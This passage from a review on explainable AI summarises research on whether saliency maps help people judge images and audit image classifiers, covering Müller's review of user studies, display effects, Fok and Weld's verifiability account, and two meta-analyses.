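The bias doesn't weaken findings that another test confirmed. The side marker changed the network's output whether or not a map first drew attention to it, and the finding that the classifier did worse on patients without drains didn't involve a map. But the published cases can't show how often maps lead to real shortcuts. To measure that, teams would have to choose their models before seeing any maps, write down what each map led them to suspect, test every suspicion, and publish even those that proved wrong.

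## What reviews of user studies find

Saliency maps seem more useful for auditing a model than for judging one patient or part, and the user studies show a similar divide. Müller searched four databases in February 2024, followed up citations, and included 68 studies from 52 publications. Each study measured how well people did a task with saliency maps from a real neural network, compared with their performance in another condition, such as seeing the AI's prediction alone. She excluded studies that only asked people whether they trusted or understood the AI. She also excluded studies with simulated maps, so the experiment with simulated boxes on X-rays would not have qualified.

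Müller set no minimum standard of quality for the studies in her review because she wanted to cover as many circumstances as possible. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 42 tested lay people, and 47 used general collections of everyday pictures. Six used medical images. The other specialist images were sonar scans and chess positions, so the review offers little direct evidence about factories.

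### Counting benefits, costs and null results

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no maps. Of these, 26 (55%) found a benefit, 14 (30%) found a disadvantage and 33 (70%) found no effect. The counts add up to more than 47 because at least 13 studies had more than one kind of outcome.

Müller warns against reading much into these percentages, because they count a study whenever an outcome occurred anywhere in it, however small or inconsistent the outcome was. If maps raised accuracy on nine kinds of image and lowered it on a tenth, the study would count once as a benefit and once as a harm, just like a study in which the two were evenly balanced. So 55% is not the probability that a map will help. Müller instead looked for the circumstances in which maps helped or harmed.

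### Judging the image and judging the AI

Whether saliency maps helped people depended most on the task. They helped more often with tasks about the AI, such as predicting its label or finding its biases, than with tasks about the image, such as looking for a defect.

In image tasks, unlike the other kind, maps usually helped only if the AI was right. Müller cites a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues in which maps of correct predictions helped medical experts decide whether a disease was present. When there was no disease, the maps led physicians to diagnose one.

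In tasks about the AI itself, maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong. Yang and colleagues (2022) asked participants to predict an AI's label and found that maps helped when the label was wrong but not when it was right. They suggest that people expect the AI to find an image easy if they find it easy themselves. A map that marks an odd place corrects that expectation. When the AI is right about an easy image, people have already guessed its answer, so the map can only mislead them.

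Even within AI tasks, whether maps help depends largely on why the AI fails. In three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022), people had to predict the AI's label. Maps helped when the AI relied on a bias, and when it had learned to tell two similar kinds of leaf apart. They didn't help when it confused two similar species of fox. In that case, the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions, much as a map can highlight both a tumour and a blood vessel on an X-ray.

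The most consistent evidence that saliency maps help people came from tasks where they looked for biases and bugs. Müller counts the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence of a benefit, although Adebayo and colleagues judged the maps a failure.

Müller also cites a 2023 study by Achtibat and colleagues in which maps helped people recognise that an AI relied on an irrelevant feature, but helped less when the AI did not rely on one. This fits the earlier finding that maps of sound models can highlight a harmless tag.

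### Experts and medical images

Müller found that experts who classified medical images usually gained nothing from maps, but radiologists did better with them in an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, published after her search. The result fits her broader pattern, since the radiologists followed more correct predictions but did not overrule more wrong ones. However, their gain came entirely from X-rays without a lesion, the kind of case in which Sayres and colleagues found that maps did harm. With so few medical studies, it is hard to tell whether the images, the AI or the way the maps were drawn explains the difference.

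Maps consistently helped in only one kind of image task, in which people learned to tell similar categories apart rather than making decisions with an AI's help. In two studies, people who saw maps as feedback during training did better on a later test. This suggests that maps might help a trainee inspector learn where to look, even if they do little to improve an experienced inspector's next decision.

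### How people misread maps

Müller lists several biases that recur across the studies. When a map marks an informative part of the image, people tend to infer that the AI is correct. They may then agree with it more often without becoming more accurate, and repeat its mistakes. In a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues, maps made people agree more with predictions the AI was unsure of and less with confident ones.

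Better maps do not necessarily solve this problem. Müller found that distorting the maps or moving them to irrelevant places had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. In one study, well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Müller suspects that map quality matters little in many experiments because people don't need the information the maps provide. If so, these experiments are a poor guide to tasks where people do need help finding something.

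Professionals misread maps too. Balayn and colleagues (2022) found that people looking for bugs in image classifiers sometimes stopped after seeing one apparent fault in only a few examples. That fault might not have affected the rest of the data, and other faults could have remained. For example, an auditor of the COVID-19 networks who stopped at the side marker would have missed their other shortcuts.

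Participants in the same study also tended to assume that whatever the map marked was relevant if the prediction was correct and irrelevant if the prediction was wrong. Someone who reasons this way can't discover that a model based a correct prediction on irrelevant parts of the image.

### The same map in different colours

Whether a map looks sensible depends partly on how the software draws it. To measure this, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps of everyday objects. A third saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw a mask that only separated high values from low ones. For each of 60 images, participants saw the same map drawn nine times with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and picked the versions that captured the object well.

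When a map covered the object but spilled well beyond it, people accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions, compared with 2.4 when it covered only a small part of the object. For maps that spilled over, they accepted more versions of contour maps (4.2) and heatmaps (3.9) than of masks (2.6). People could probably discount the surroundings where the colours were faint, whereas a mask marks every place equally strongly.

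A viewer may therefore take a large Grad-CAM patch over a nodule and the surrounding lung as good agreement with the label "lesion". Raising the lowest value that the software colours would shrink the patch without changing the network or its prediction. In the heatmaps that Zhao and colleagues tested, this lower limit influenced people's judgements more than the upper limit.

The participants judged whether the map fitted an object whose outline they could see, not whether a prediction was correct. They also compared nine versions side by side, while a radiologist normally sees one. But there is some evidence that display choices also affect diagnosis. Müller describes a 2024 study by Famiglini and colleagues on bone fractures, in which more experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with an ordinary heatmap than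 with one coloured red or blue to show whether there was a fracture.

### When checking is easier than working it out

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a theory of why explanations so often fail. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. Finding out whether there is a way through can take a long search, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall.

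The saving is easy to calculate if the check is conclusive. Let $w$ be the time it takes to work out an answer, $c$ the time it takes to check one, and $a$ the share of the AI's answers that are right. Someone who checks every answer and works out only those that fail spends an average of

$$c+(1-a)w$$

on each, which is less than $w$ as long as $c<aw$. If working out an answer takes ten seconds, checking takes two and the AI is right 90% of the time, the average falls from ten seconds to three.

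A missing component on a circuit board is almost as easy to check as a path through a maze. The worker compares the bright patch on the saliency map with the reference photograph and sees the gap. If the patch turns out to be dust, the worker still has to search the rest of the board, just as a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. The problem is worse when the AI passes a board, because a map without bright patches gives the worker nothing to check.

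A saliency map can save a radiologist the search for a faint lung nodule, which is valuable if the nodule is hidden behind a rib. But if the difficulty is in telling a nodule from a blood vessel, the map doesn't make that judgement easier. When the AI detects no lesion, the radiologist can confirm this only by examining both lungs.

This account explains why workers caught more of the AI's errors with heatmaps while radiologists did not, and why maps added little in most of the reader experiments. Fok and Weld also point out that a map can look plausible when the AI is wrong, and that people who notice a map highlighting irrelevant evidence may reject a correct answer, as happened with the malignant breast lesion. Even if they avoid that mistake, they still have to work out the answer themselves.

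But checking can't explain most of the improvement in the factory. By the reconstruction above, about seven of the 10.5 extra correct decisions per worker came on faultless boards that the AI had passed, where there was no highlighted defect to verify. Checking is similarly hard to credit for the radiologists' gain on lesion-free X-rays. Fok and Weld's alternative explanation is that explanations make people trust the AI more, which improves results when the AI is better than the person. That is plausible here, since the AI alone outperformed the groups that saw only its score. A rise in accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence that people checked the AI's answers. Heatmaps also didn't noticeably shorten the time workers spent on each board, as they might have if they made checking easier.

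To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, they found no clear case of such an improvement that they could credit to the explanation. However, they classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known. Only a few of the tasks involved classifying images, and none involved X-rays or manufactured parts.

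Fok and Weld also object to calling every acceptance of a wrong prediction overreliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, it is sensible to follow the AI, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the AI was *expected* to do better than the person. By that standard, some of the radiologists who accepted the AI's errors acted reasonably, although the patients would still have received the wrong diagnosis.

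Fok and Weld's account covers only single decisions. They accept that explanations may help people debug or audit a model, which agrees with Müller's finding about AI tasks. Their account also implies that faithfulness matters less for a single decision than for an audit. A map that points to a missing capacitor helps the worker even if the AI relied on something else, but it would mislead anyone trying to find out what the AI relied on.

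### Explanations against AI advice alone

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into one estimate, have measured how much adding explanations to an AI's advice changes people's performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covers nine articles, only two of which involved images. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27. Both express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is one percentage point.

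| Average effect on accuracy (95% interval) | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, compared with no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations, compared with AI alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People clearly did better with an AI that gave explanations than with no AI, but nearly all of that benefit came from the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues found no statistically significant added effect of explanations. Haag reviewed more studies and found a small but statistically significant effect.

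That effect may partly reflect weak methods. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. Explanations added 0.28 in high-risk studies and a non-significant 0.05 in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero. A statistical test showed no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

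Haag's review therefore makes the estimate more precise but does not change the overall conclusion much. It covers many kinds of data and explanation, so effects could still be larger for particular tasks. Senoner and colleagues reported gains far above the review's average, with effect sizes of about 0.5 for radiologists and 1 for factory workers, by a rough conversion from their confidence intervals. Haag also left out studies in which people predicted the AI's output, which excludes many of the AI tasks where Müller found maps most useful. An average over all decisions also doesn't show whether people became better or worse at catching the AI's errors.
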